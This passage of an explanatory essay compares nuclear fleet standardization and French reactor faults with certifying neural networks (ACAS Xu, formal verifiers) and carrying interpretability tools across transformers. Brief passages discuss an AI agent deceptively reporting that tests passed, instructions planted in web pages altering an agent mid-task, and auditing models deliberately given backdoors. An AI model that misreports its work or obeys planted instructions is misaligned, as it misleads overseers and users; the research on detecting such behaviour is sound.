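A company that runs a dozen different reactors can still standardize how it plans maintenance, records faults and trains staff. In daily operation, this seems to have made up for much of the American fleet's lack of a common design.

### Too much carbon in the steel

The French fleet's faults show more clearly how a shared design helps inspectors. In the first case, the reactors shared a supplier more than a design.

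When a large steel ingot cools, carbon gathers in the metal that solidifies last. The forge is supposed to cut that part away. If too much remains, the finished piece has a region of more brittle steel where a crack could spread more easily, especially if cold water suddenly chilled the metal. In 2014, tests on a part made in the same way as the lid of Flamanville's new reactor vessel found about 0.30 per cent carbon, where the specification allowed 0.22. The part came from Creusot Forge, a French plant that had supplied the nuclear industry for decades.

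ASN asked EDF to look for the same problem in other large forgings. By June 2016 EDF had identified 18 reactors that might have it in the bowl-shaped bases of their steam generators, the vessels in which the second circuit of water boils. Sixteen were 900 MW reactors and two were N4s. Twelve of the 18 had bases from Japan Casting & Forging, and these had the highest carbon levels, up to 0.39 per cent.

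Investigators needed manufacturing records to find those 18, because the design drawings couldn't identify them. Reactors in one series could have bases from different forges, and a forge could supply more than one series. Some of the records were unreliable. In 2016 Creusot Forge's owner, Areva, disclosed irregularities in about 400 of the forge's files, some of them decades old. About 50 of those files concerned parts in French reactors that were still running.

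EDF had already stopped some of the affected reactors for maintenance. In October ASN ordered it to check the last five of the twelve reactors with Japanese parts within three months, without waiting for their scheduled shutdowns. EDF therefore had to shut down reactors as winter approached. Its French reactors produced 384 terawatt-hours in 2016, down from 417 in 2015, although other shutdowns accounted for some of the drop. ASN let the reactors restart once EDF had shown that the steel was tough enough and had agreed to heat and cool the water more gradually.

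### Cracks at Civaux

The second fault came from the layout of the pipes, and here the reactor series mattered a great deal. On 21 October 2021 EDF told ASN that an ultrasonic inspection at Civaux 1, an N4 reactor, had picked up signals near the welds on either side of a pipe bend, on all four lines of the safety injection system. The system pumps water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the reactor if a main pipe breaks. According to EDF (2023), inspectors had found nothing there in 2011.

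ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on the safety injection system* (2021) describes how EDF cut out the suspect pieces for laboratory analysis and shut down Civaux 2 early to check the same places, where it found similar signals. In December the laboratory identified stress corrosion, in which metal under constant tension cracks in a chemical environment that it would otherwise withstand. Engineers had not expected it in these pipes because they considered the stainless steel resistant.

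Inspectors had been looking for thermal fatigue, which is caused by repeated heating and cooling and had cracked another cooling pipe at Civaux 1 in 1998. The ten-yearly checks used an ultrasonic method suited to finding it, but ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2* (2022) explains that this method was worse at detecting stress corrosion. At the other two N4 reactors, Chooz B1 and B2, inspectors had seen signals during earlier checks and classed them as spurious. EDF now shut both reactors and inspected them again, and the first results from B2 resembled those at Civaux. It also reviewed old inspection results from all its reactors for other dismissed signals.

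A shared inspection method can therefore miss the same defect across a whole fleet. But EDF could reinterpret old data within weeks because it had kept the dismissed signals on file and knew that the four reactors had the same pipes.

Then a routine check found the same kind of cracking, though less of it, at Penly 1, a 1,300 MW reactor with a different design. EDF could no longer treat this as a problem with the N4 alone. By spring 2022, it had 12 reactors shut down for inspection or repair. World Nuclear News' *French regulator gives update on corrosion issue* lists four N4s, five 1,300 MW reactors and three 900 MW reactors. Together they had a capacity of about 15,000 MW, a quarter of the fleet's total, and could have generated about 11 terawatt-hours a month at full power.

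EDF cut out more pipe sections and compared the results. ASN reports that the shape of the lines and the stresses from heat and pressure mattered most, which allowed EDF to rank its reactors by risk. The four N4s and the twelve P'4s were the most exposed, while the older series, which had a different layout, were much less exposed. EDF also developed an ultrasonic method that could measure the depth of a crack without cutting out the pipe. CLI Cattenom (2022), the public information commission for the Cattenom plant, recorded cracks up to 5.6 mm deep in N4 reactors and said the new method could measure flaws from 2 mm.

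After the crack at Civaux, French inspectors could narrow the search to 16 reactors in about nine months because the country's 56 reactors were built to shared designs. If all 56 designs had been unrelated, inspectors could have learned very little from Civaux about which other plants to open up, and the regulator would have had to choose between checking every reactor and waiting for the next leak.

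The ranking was wrong in at least one place. In early 2023 EDF found a crack 23 mm deep at Penly 1, in a pipe wall 27 mm thick. The pipe belonged to a line that EDF had considered low-risk because of its shape. But workers had repaired the weld twice during construction, which had probably changed the stresses in the metal. ASN required EDF to revise its programme, and EDF gave repaired welds higher priority. As at Aloha Airlines, inspectors needed each unit's own history as well as the drawings.

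EDF's reactors produced 279 terawatt-hours in 2022, down from 361 in 2021. The company had expected between 330 and 360 before the corrosion was discovered. Corrosion caused part of the shortfall, but ASN notes that EDF had already planned an unusual number of long shutdowns to overhaul its older reactors, and had postponed other maintenance during the pandemic. There were also strikes in the autumn. At the end of August, 32 of the 56 reactors were out of service. Over the year, France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in four decades, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine was driving up the price of gas.

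ASN had warned in 2013 that the electricity system needed enough spare capacity to cope with a fault common to several reactors. Spare capacity lets the regulator keep the benefits of a shared design. A more varied fleet also offers some protection, though different designs can still fail together. Without either, a regulator that finds a common fault comes under pressure to let reactors run when it would rather shut them down.

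### American licensing in 2026

The United States is rewriting its reactor rules under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 and which requires the NRC to license reactors faster. The first large result was Part 53, which the NRC (2026) issued in March, almost two years before Congress's deadline. Part 50 was written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to request exemptions from rules that didn't fit. Part 53 works for any type of reactor and sets safety goals that developers can meet in different ways. It took effect on 29 April as an option alongside Parts 50 and 52.

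Part 53 will probably make the American fleet more varied, since it removes an obstacle to unusual designs. Other proposals encourage companies to build the same design repeatedly. In April the NRC (2026) proposed Part 57, a simpler route for very small reactors that companies hope to produce in large numbers. In July it proposed a package of about 550 pages and took comments until the end of August. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a plan to raise the maximum term of a reactor manufacturing licence from 15 years to 40, so that a factory could keep making one approved design for decades.

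The same package would remove "increased standardization" from the grounds on which the NRC can change a certified design. This could weaken standardization, because the NRC would lose a reason to bring differing versions of a design back into line, or strengthen it, because companies could be more confident that an approved design would stay the same. According to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026), a further proposal in September would abolish the expiry date of standard design approvals, which are less binding than certifications.

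Two changes make the NRC rely more on earlier reviews. A rule finalized in October lets companies support an application with test results from demonstration reactors built for the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. In November the NRC announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new designs and other significant safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Both changes make sense if new reactors resemble those already reviewed.

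Some of the other proposals look riskier in light of the French faults. The July package includes optional quality rules that would, "when appropriate", end NRC oversight of suppliers, and the September package would reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. EDF found the brittle steel through its suppliers' manufacturing records, and recognized the cracks at Chooz from inspection signals once thought worthless. A regulator that plans to approve one design for a hundred reactors needs more of that information, because each fault it misses will be in more reactors.

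### How long an AI model stays the same

Certifying a design under Part 52 is worthwhile only if the design outlasts the review. The NRC took almost four years to certify the AP1000, and the AP1000 reactors at Vogtle are meant to run for at least 60 years. OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after releasing GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, OpenAI would introduce more than twenty new versions during a review as long as the AP1000's.

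Speed alone wouldn't rule out a licence if inspectors could review only the changes. American plant operators can make many modifications without asking the NRC first, as long as the change causes no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Operators can judge this because a new valve affects the systems it connects to, and engineers have drawings of those systems. When EDF replaced a cracked pipe bend, it didn't have to re-examine the turbine.

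A developer that trains a model further to remove one fault may change any of its weights, and has no equivalent of engineering drawings to consult. An applicant under the NRC's October rule can list the differences between a demonstration reactor and a commercial one. The AI developer can also list every changed weight, but may still not know which changes matter for safety.

A government could get around this by licensing one frozen version of a model for a particular use, such as running part of a power grid, and forbidding the operator to update it without a new review. Because the model would stay fixed, its deployment checks could resemble ITAAC, with a list of permitted tools, access limits and shutdown tests to pass at each site. But the operator would have an older and less capable model, and any fault found after the licence was issued would remain until the developer had retrained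 the model and the regulator had reviewed the result. Few customers would accept that for a general-purpose assistant whose maker replaces it every few months.

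## Neural networks seeking approval for use in aircraft

Aviation regulators already face a small version of this problem, because companies want to put neural networks with fixed weights and one narrow task on board aircraft. Researchers have studied one example, an experimental version of ACAS Xu, in particular detail. It computes how an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another. Its networks are tiny, and engineers know what each one should output.

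### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems meant to improve on the collision-avoidance equipment in today's large airliners. Its designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions with uncertain results, and a computer scores each possible action in each situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the result as a table with seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the system's previous advice. For each of 120 million combinations, the table holds five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for weak and strong turns to the left and right.

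That makes 600 million numbers, or more than two gigabytes, even after engineers had thinned out the original table by a factor of 180. Older aircraft computers can't hold that much, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues wanted a version smaller than 120 megabytes. They trained a neural network with about 600,000 weights to calculate the scores, so the aircraft wouldn't have to store the table. The network took up 2.4 megabytes, and its choice of action differed from the table's at about 2 per cent of the grid points. Decision trees, the best alternative, differed at more than 6 per cent when limited to 100 megabytes.

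In many situations the two best actions have nearly equal scores, so a small numerical error can put them in the wrong order. Julian and colleagues therefore changed the training to penalize errors more heavily when they lowered the best action's score or raised another's. The network reproduced 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turning advice with the new penalty, compared with 72 to 74 per cent with ordinary training.

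The network was also 50 times slower than the table, and the system may have to handle 30 intruders and update its advice every second. The engineers split the table by its nine values for the time until loss of vertical separation and its five values for the previous advice, then trained a small network for each of the 45 combinations. Only one of these networks has to run in any situation, which made the system as fast as it was with the table.

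In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of 45 networks had about 25 per cent more near collisions than the table. Part of the cause was in the training data. The table's designers had added a penalty for declaring "clear of conflict" too early, and the penalty stopped abruptly at the edge of a region. The networks could not reproduce this jump well, and training them to fit it made their scores less accurate elsewhere. Julian and colleagues took the penalty out of the training data and used ordinary software to add it back afterwards. After one more correction to the training, the networks had about as many near collisions as the table, though they reversed their advice slightly more often.

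### What Reluplex proved

Distances and speeds vary continuously, so no number of simulations can cover every case. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) looked for mathematical proofs instead. Each of the 45 networks has about 13,000 weights and 300 hidden units, which work like the two-input unit described earlier.

That unit shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose it computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and each input can be anything from 0 to 0.4. The inputs add up to at most 0.8, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most −0.2, and we know without running the unit that its output is always 0. If the inputs can go up to 0.6, their sum can reach 1.2, and the unit is sometimes on and sometimes off. A verifier, meaning a program that searches for such proofs, can then treat "on" and "off" as separate cases, because the unit follows a linear formula in each.

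With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues wrote, avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that would violate the property, and splits a unit into two cases only if simpler adjustments keep failing. Each split narrows the possible values of other units, and Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the units left none undecided. If every case leads to a contradiction, no violating input exists and the property holds. Otherwise Reluplex produces a counterexample, which engineers can check by running it through the network.

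One of the properties covers an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the intruder's direction and ψ is its heading, both in radians relative to the aircraft's own heading. Speeds are in feet per second. The best action is the one with the lowest score.

For every input with 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960:

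score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

In other words, the network never advises "clear of conflict" in that situation. The table groups the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested.

| Property | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| Same situation: "clear" is never the worst action | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
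| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder close on one side: strong turn to the other (two properties) | 1 each | Both proved |
| Intruder far away: "clear" (two properties) | 1 each | Both proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
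| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear" or weak left | 1 | False |

The proof of the property about an approaching intruder rules out one absurd output, but it doesn't show that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. At the speeds the property covers, the aircraft close at 1,940 feet a second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they would meet or pass in less than a second. A turn of three degrees a second, the strongest the system can advise, would make almost no difference in that time. Avoiding a collision also depends on how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an analysis of that motion.

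The second property was false for 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that this was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may give "clear" a poor score even when the intruder is far away, and the property wrongly ruled this out. Formal proof shares this weakness with DO-178C, since both depend on someone writing the right requirements. The last property in the table was more useful as a test. Its counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that simulations had also shown, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

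A proof also applies to only one set of weights and assumes that the sensors supply correct inputs. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, so Katz and colleagues could not completely rule out a wrong answer caused by rounding.

### Verifiers in 2026

Verifiers have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 programs that competed on a shared set of problems. The competition applies the first four ACAS Xu properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. Three verifiers solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in 47. In 2017 Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove a single property for 41 networks. Engineers who retrain the ACAS Xu networks today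 could recheck all the properties in six hours at most.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network. Each property was that limited changes to certain pixels of a particular picture would not change the network's answer.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how much anyone can prove about it, because the range of inputs also matters. In one set of problems, about cameras on indoor robots, verifiers settled 99 of 100, but the camera movements are minute, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, built from small image classifiers chosen to be hard to verify, the winner settled only 38 of 60.

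Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are harder still to verify. The competition's main transformer problems used two image classifiers with only 68,000 to 76,000 weights, which the proposers had simplified to make verification feasible. The overall winner proved 123 of 200 properties. Another program, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the proposers had removed pictures with known counterexamples, so the test would probably not have revealed whether a program was reporting proofs of false properties. A language model with 100 billion weights is more than a million times larger than either network.

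Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The fourth-placed entry gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. An inspector can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a verifier's claim to have proved a property is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

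Some of the problems come from Collins Aerospace, which supplied three networks that use sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. One kind of property requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings are within given limits. Seven verifiers solved all 62 of these problems, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. The networks take several hundred inputs, but each produces a single number with a clear meaning, which makes them much better candidates for formal proof than a chatbot.

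### Properties nobody can write down

All these properties have the same form: for every input x in a set X, the network's output f(x) satisfies an inequality. To use this form, engineers must describe X in numbers and know which output values would be unsafe.

The formula to be verified can sometimes include the outside world. In one set of problems, the property to verify was that a drone's controller would keep the drone stable. The proposers trained a small network to approximate the drone's motion and joined it to the controller, and two verifiers solved all 80 problems. This worked because a drone's motion follows known equations, whereas nobody has equations for how a person will interpret a chatbot's answer.

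Suppose an AI agent tells its user, "All the tests passed." The words are the same whether the tests passed or not, so no inequality about the output alone can separate an honest report from a deceptive one. Including the test log in the input would help in this case. But to prove that the model never deceives anyone about tests, engineers would have to mathematically define every log that records a failure and every answer that would mislead a reader about it. They would also have to distinguish deception from honest mistakes, and that distinction may depend on what information the model had and how it used it.

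The user's intent raises a different difficulty, because much of it never reaches the model. Two people may type "clean up this folder" when one wants the files sorted and the other wants old ones deleted. A formula about the model's input and output can't refer to a wish that appears in neither. Ordinary software can block deletions the user hasn't approved, but that is only a small part of following someone's intent.

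The competition's *safeNLP* problems come closest to a formal property of a chatbot. European law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, so a developer might want proof that a system recognizes the question "are you a robot?" however a user phrases it. To create the problems, researchers took such questions, along with medical queries, and generated variations with typing errors, changed words and new phrasing. They used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, then found the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the variations of a question. The property to be proved was that a small classifier, with 128 hidden units, labels every point in the box correctly.

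Two verifiers settled all 1,080 problems and found the property true in 418 of them. A counterexample doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier would mislabel a real question, since some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence. A proof doesn't cover every phrasing either, because a new one could fall outside the box. Even a perfect result would apply only to the classifier, so the chatbot could still answer a correctly labelled question by saying it was human.

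### How regulators are adapting

EASA (2026) explained to Asian and Pacific regulators in September why ordinary certification doesn't fit learned systems. Engineers may not be able to describe such a system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, and they can't separate that behaviour from the data and training that produced it. EASA therefore asks for additional evidence about the data, the training and the system's use, while keeping the same expectations for safety.

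The agency's AI roadmap classifies systems by how much they leave to people. At Level 0, AI processes information without any link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. EASA's concept papers describe in more detail the evidence it expects from applicants. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to implement the European Union's AI Act in aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build this general framework into the regulations for each area of aviation.

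The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles but no certification criteria. It recommends introducing AI in small steps, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm, and working within existing aviation rules as far as possible. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service.

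Manufacturers and regulators also need an agreed development process for machine learning, like the one they have for ordinary software in DO-178C. Two standards bodies, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE, have been working on one since 2019 through a joint committee (G-34 at SAE, WG-114 at EUROCAE). SAE calls the planned standard ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee also plans a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Developers train language models partly this way.

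| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA roadmap, version 2.0 | Published May 2023 |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2 published March 2024, Issue 3 proposed June 2026 |
| EASA detailed specifications | Proposed November 2025, with a second proposal planned for 2026 |
| FAA roadmap | Published 2024 |
| SAE/EUROCAE standard | Draft opened for comment August 2025, publication planned for June 2026 |
| SAE/EUROCAE analysis of reinforcement learning | Planned for June 2027 |

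Julian and colleagues wrote in 2018 that no certified, safety-critical aircraft system had used a neural network. In its September 2026 overview, EASA says that developers are exploring AI to assist aircrews and air traffic controllers, but it doesn't mention any neural network approved for a safety-critical task. EASA also lists large language models among the emerging technologies to be discussed at a conference that month.

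### The same conditions for a language model

EASA expects an applicant to declare an operational domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, and to show that it performs safely there. For ACAS Xu, this could be a list of numerical limits, such as distances up to ten nautical miles and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Ordinary software can check almost instantly whether an encounter is within those limits. The developer of a general-purpose language model can declare that it isn't for medical diagnosis, but a user may describe symptoms in the middle of a conversation about work. To detect this, the developer usually needs another learned model to judge what the text means, and that model makes mistakes of its own.

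The data must also represent the conditions in that domain. ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case because the original table supplies the intended answer at each of its 120 million points. A network that recognizes runways through a camera would need correctly labeled pictures taken in fog, glare and snow. Developers of language models collect enormous amounts of text from many sources, but they have no complete list of the situations the model should handle and no table of correct answers. An inspector could still ask how a developer selected and protected its data, as EASA suggests, and could examine the smaller datasets used in later rounds of training more closely. These checks would help find bad data but could not show that the data were complete.

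Evidence gathered before approval can remain valid in service if the network's weights are frozen. The ACAS Xu networks would not learn during a flight, and developers of language models also usually keep a released version's weights fixed. But the only past advice that affects ACAS Xu's next advisory is the previous one, which has five possible values, so engineers can test the networks for each. A language model's next action may depend on the whole conversation so far, including web pages and files that contain instructions from strangers, so its behaviour can change during a task even if its weights stay fixed.

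Engineers can also combine a safety monitor, like the one Rushby recommends, with a conventional backup that takes over if the network's output looks unsafe or the aircraft leaves the approved domain. This requires a reliable way to recognize danger and a safe alternative. Suppose another aircraft is 20,000 feet ahead at the same height, and the two are closing head-on at 1,000 feet a second. They will collide in 20 seconds unless one turns, so a few lines of code could reject the advice "clear of conflict" and substitute a standard turn.

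A company that uses a language model for customer service also has an alternative: it can pass the conversation to an employee. But no conventional program can take over from an agent that is halfway through repairing a company's servers. Stopping the agent could leave the servers in a worse state than before, so the developer would need to plan how to undo each step.

EASA treats human oversight as something to design and test, and warns that people may trust a system too much or too little. A pilot whose system gives only five possible instructions can learn what each one means and practise responding. Someone supervising a language model may have to judge a long piece of code or a legal argument, perhaps on a subject where the model outperforms them.

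These conditions are easier to meet if a company gives the model a narrower job. For example, the model might sort maintenance reports into twenty categories, with ordinary software rejecting any other answer and employees checking a sample. If the model failed, employees could sort the reports themselves. The company could freeze the model and test it on thousands of past reports whose categories are known. This wouldn't prove that the model sorts every report correctly, but the company could measure the error rate and decide whether the consequences of those errors were acceptable.

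EASA suggests that aviation organizations may not need to formally qualify an AI tool they use in their own work if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An organization that relies on the output without this check should qualify the tool to a standard that reflects the risk. An engineer could therefore use a language model to write flight software if the software then passed every check that DO-178C requires of human-written code.

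## The transformer as a shared design: do inspection tools carry over between models?

A verifier can prove facts about a network's output without anyone knowing what its hidden units do. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those units do, and the common architecture helps them because transformers are all made of the same few kinds of parts, connected in much the same way. An inspector who has learned to measure something in one model can find the corresponding place in another, but it is harder to say whether the measurement means the same thing there.

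### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An open model with about eight billion weights might use 4,096 numbers per token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer computes an adjustment from the vector and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

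A typical layer makes two adjustments. Leaving out some rescaling, they are:

x ← x + attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)

x ← x + MLP(x)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. In "Marie lost her keys, so she", it can carry information about Marie to the position of "she". The other block, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one token's vector at a time. It contains thousands of hidden units, called neurons, like the two-input unit described earlier. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the running total, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to predict the next token.

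An inspector can take readings at the same places in any transformer: the running vector after a chosen layer, the attention between tokens, and the neuron activations.

### Probes, autoencoders and interventions

The simplest instrument is a probe. To test whether a model represents that a text is in French, an inspector records the running vector x for many French and English texts, then fits w and b so that w·x + b is positive for the French texts and negative for the English ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used probes limited to one or a few neurons to locate the neurons most relevant to a given property of the text. A successful probe shows that the model contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Probes also detect only the properties that inspectors think to test for.

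A sparse autoencoder needs no such list in advance. It is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. It converts a vector h into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from that list:

z = s(Eh + b)

h ≈ Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors, and s is a simple function that sets many entries to zero. Each entry of z is called a feature. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives two ways to work out what a feature stands for. One is to find the inputs that activate it most strongly, and the other is to change it and watch what the model does. An autoencoder identifies the recurring patterns that make up the activations only approximately, because it never rebuilds h perfectly.

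In an intervention, the experimenter changes an activation while the model is running. At Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. They traced the change to attention, which no longer picked out the correct option, and found a refusal feature that seemed responsible. Turning this feature down raised accuracy to 93 per cent. The intervention showed that the feature helped cause the wrong answers, whereas a probe could have shown only that it was present.

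Even so, one successful intervention isn't enough to establish what a direction in the running vector means. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, built one vector that steers a model towards four tasks, depending on how strongly the experimenter applies it. An inspector who tested it at only one of those strengths would give it a label that is wrong at the other three.

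### Running, refitting and finding the same thing

Inspection tools can carry over between models in three senses that are easy to confuse. The same software may run on a new model, the same method may work after refitting, or a finding about the old model may still hold for the new one.

Software carries over between models most easily. Neuronpedia, a website where laboratories publish interpretability results, holds more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data. Researchers can browse probes and features from many models through one interface, which saves them work, but they cannot yet use the label on one model's feature to learn about another model.

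The Jacobian lens, for example, has to be refitted for each model because it depends on the model's weights. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed it at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, to show which concepts a model is poised to put into words partway through its computation, even if it never does. Researchers fit the lens by averaging, over many tokens, how a small change in the running vector would affect what comes later. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens* page offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B.

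Refitting a tool to a new model takes some care. Neuronpedia found that experimenters could easily push smaller models too far, and had to intervene on fewer layers to get the result they wanted. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some tokens add so much noise that they corrupt the average, and built an improved lens that mostly discards them. They demonstrated it on Qwen3.6-27B, an open Chinese model. So a method from one company can work on another company's model, but somebody has to check each new fit.

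### Why part numbers don't match

Findings about one model may not carry over to another, although the tools can. If neuron 2 in layer 10 of one model responds to French, the neuron in the same position in another model probably does something else, even if both models have the same architecture.

To see why, take an MLP block that computes

f(x) = W₂ s(W₁x)

where s acts on each neuron separately. Each row of W₁ holds the weights with which one neuron reads the running vector, and the matching column of W₂ is the vector that this neuron adds back. Now swap two neurons by exchanging their rows in W₁ and their columns in W₂. Each one reads and adds exactly what it did before, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so f(x) stays the same for every x. In matrix form, let P be any reordering and Pᵀ the matrix that undoes it. Because s treats each neuron separately, s(PW₁x) = P s(W₁x),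 and so

(W₂Pᵀ) s(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP s(W₁x) = W₂ s(W₁x)

Four neurons have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 equivalent orderings, and for a thousand neurons the number has 2,568 digits. Training starts from random weights and favours no particular ordering, so two runs will almost certainly end up with different orderings.

The FAA could order airlines to inspect a particular joint on every 737 of a certain age because the joint was in the same place on each. A similar order to inspect neuron 2 of layer 10 in every transformer would not work, because the neurons in that position are unrelated from one model to the next.

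Versions of one model are an exception. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and keeps the neurons in the same order, so an inspector can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, made this comparison on models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors and other bad behaviour. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had, and that the comparison helps an auditor find the hidden behaviour. A family of models fine-tuned from one original is therefore the closest thing in AI to a series of reactors built from the same drawings with different modifications.

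Researchers have to match parts by function when they compare models that different companies trained from scratch. They run the same text through both models and pair the neurons or features that activate on the same tokens. This deals with the reordering, but it works only if the two models learned the same things.

### Do different models learn the same features?

Early results for single neurons were discouraging. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and found that just 1 to 5 per cent of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. Most of these neurons, which they called universal, had a clear meaning.

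Few neurons are universal, but those that are matter. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 models through training and found that universal neurons appear early. More than 80 per cent of them were still universal at later stages, and removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse. Models may resemble each other more at a larger scale. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four models trained from different random starts developed very similar large-scale structure, with some unexplained differences.

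Researchers get much better matches when they compare autoencoder features instead of neurons. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to two different architectures. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention and instead carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activations had the highest correlation with it over a million tokens. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

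| What Wang and colleagues compared with Pythia's features | Mean best-match correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model with a different random start | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

By this measure, changing the architecture reduced agreement very little. Retraining the autoencoder on the same model reduced it far more, compared with the complete agreement that two such autoencoders should ideally show. If an inspector finds a feature in one model but not in another, the difference may therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

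The average also doesn't show that the best-matched features were mostly simple ones, such as punctuation marks, digits or parts of words. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The features that matter more to an inspector, such as those for deception or harmful intent, are likely to be among the complex ones. Both models were also trained on the same data and split text into the same tokens, which is generally not true of models from competing companies.

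Models with similar features can still use different mechanisms. Wang and colleagues found that a transformer and Mamba continue repeated patterns using circuits with a similar structure, but Mamba often stores information about a token at the position of the following token. In those cases, an inspector who looked where a transformer stores the information would miss it.

Interventions can reveal larger differences. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of the internal activity in Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small, then tested both on nine kinds of fact, such as capitals and record labels. Mamba got worse at all nine, while GPT-2 got worse at two and slightly or clearly better at the other seven. The comparison is imperfect because the two models have no exactly equivalent parts to disable, but it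 suggests that a test with a known result on one architecture may not give the same result on another.

### One dictionary for several models

If models share many features, researchers could build one list of features and reuse its labels. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built such a list in *SharedSAE* for four base models of about a billion weights each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same list of features. The shared list captured 96.6 per cent as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate autoencoders did.

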